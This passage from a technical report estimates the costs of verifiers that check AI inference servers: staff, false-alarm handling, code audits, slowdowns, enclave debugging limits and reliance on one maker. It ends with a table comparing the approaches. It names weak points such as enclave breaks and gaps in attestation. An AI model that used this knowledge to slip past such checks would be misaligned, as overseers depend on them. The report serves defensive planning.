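No known study prices the people who run a verifier. The estimates here assume that an engineer costs $300,000 a year, including overheads.

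If two people must approve every change and nobody has access to more than one verifier, three verifiers need at least six engineers. They cost $1.8 million a year if they work only on the verifiers, or $360,000 if that work takes a fifth of their time. They can spend the rest of their time on other projects, as long as those projects give them no access to the inference servers or another verifier. Keeping a dedicated guard at a room around the clock takes more than four full-time guards, because a week has 168 hours.

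Investigating false alarms can cost more than the computing. Suppose the verifier wrongly flags 0.01 percent of honest tokens, the lower of the two rates that Rinberg and colleagues report. Under the small budget, it would flag about 23 honest tokens a day. Investigating them at ten minutes each would take nearly four hours a day, or about half of one engineer's time. That would cost $150,000 a year, ten times as much as the computing.

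At the same rate, re-running 1 percent of traffic would produce about 250,000 flagged tokens a day, too many for any team to investigate one by one. The company would have to combine the evidence automatically, for instance with the betting method of Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues. If it ran a separate test for each of 1,000 inference servers, and limited each test's chance of ever raising a false alarm to 1 percent, it could expect at most ten false alarms in total.

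Reviewing the code takes little time if the program is short. Two people who each read all 3,000 lines of a program at 200 lines an hour would spend 30 hours in total. An outside audit by two specialists over six weeks, at an assumed $10,000 a week each, would cost $120,000. A formal proof of the same program would take nearly four person-years and cost about $1.2 million.

Simple code also runs more slowly. Chrapek and colleagues found that Intel's tuned library was about twice as fast as the Hugging Face software on a CPU. Plain loops would also not use the processor's matrix unit, and turning that unit off could slow large batches several times over. If auditable code needed ten times as much computing, the small budget would rise to $400 a day, or $146,000 a year, which is still less than the cost of one engineer.

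### Delays, debugging and dependence on one maker

If the company updates three verifiers a week apart, the last one changes two weeks after the first. When a new inference engine needs a matching verifier, the company can delay the launch, or launch right away and check the stored records later. Launching first avoids lost business, but a thief could send out a whole model before anyone checks the records.

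Debugging takes longer in a GPU enclave. Asad and Grunseid report that Nvidia disables detailed profiling and the usual GPU timers in confidential mode because they could leak protected data. Engineers can still observe the CPU side and measure total speed. To see more, they need an unprotected GPU for testing, and an H100 costs about $30,000, according to Chrapek and colleagues.

The missing timers can also affect the running system, because some engines time several versions of a GPU kernel and keep the fastest. In confidential mode, the timers can even return negative values, so the engine may choose a poor version. That version may also round differently from the one the inference server uses. The builder can prevent this by choosing the kernels in advance.

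A company that relies on one chip maker also depends on that maker's prices and security fixes. AMD took almost four months to release its first fixes after researchers reported Fabricked. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same check in enclaves from several makers, so that each party can choose which attestation to trust, but they warn that an attacker could then steal the model by breaking any one enclave. The company also has to build and test its software for each platform.

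Using several GPUs also means accepting a gap in the attestation. Yin and Wang point out that the host runs the software that connects B300 GPUs to one another, and attestation does not yet cover that software or its settings.

The table compares protected hardware, simple code and independent operation. The staff costs and the tenfold slowdown are estimates.

| Approach | Money | Delay | Staff | Remaining risk |
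|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected hardware | 1–8% more computing in the best tests, 30–40% if poorly configured; small CPU enclaves can double the price per token | Harder debugging; months of waiting for some security fixes | Specialists in attestation and GPU software | Physical attacks, new hardware flaws and dependence on one maker |
| Simple code | Perhaps ten times the computing, or $400 a day for the small budget; about $120,000 for an outside audit | Every release waits for review and a new reproducible build | Two reviewers for each change | Mistakes that reviewers miss; closed GPU libraries |
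| Three independent verifiers | Three times the computing of one; $360,000 to $1.8 million a year for engineers | Two weeks to update all three | At least six engineers with no shared access | False logs, shared mistakes and more copies of the weights to steal |
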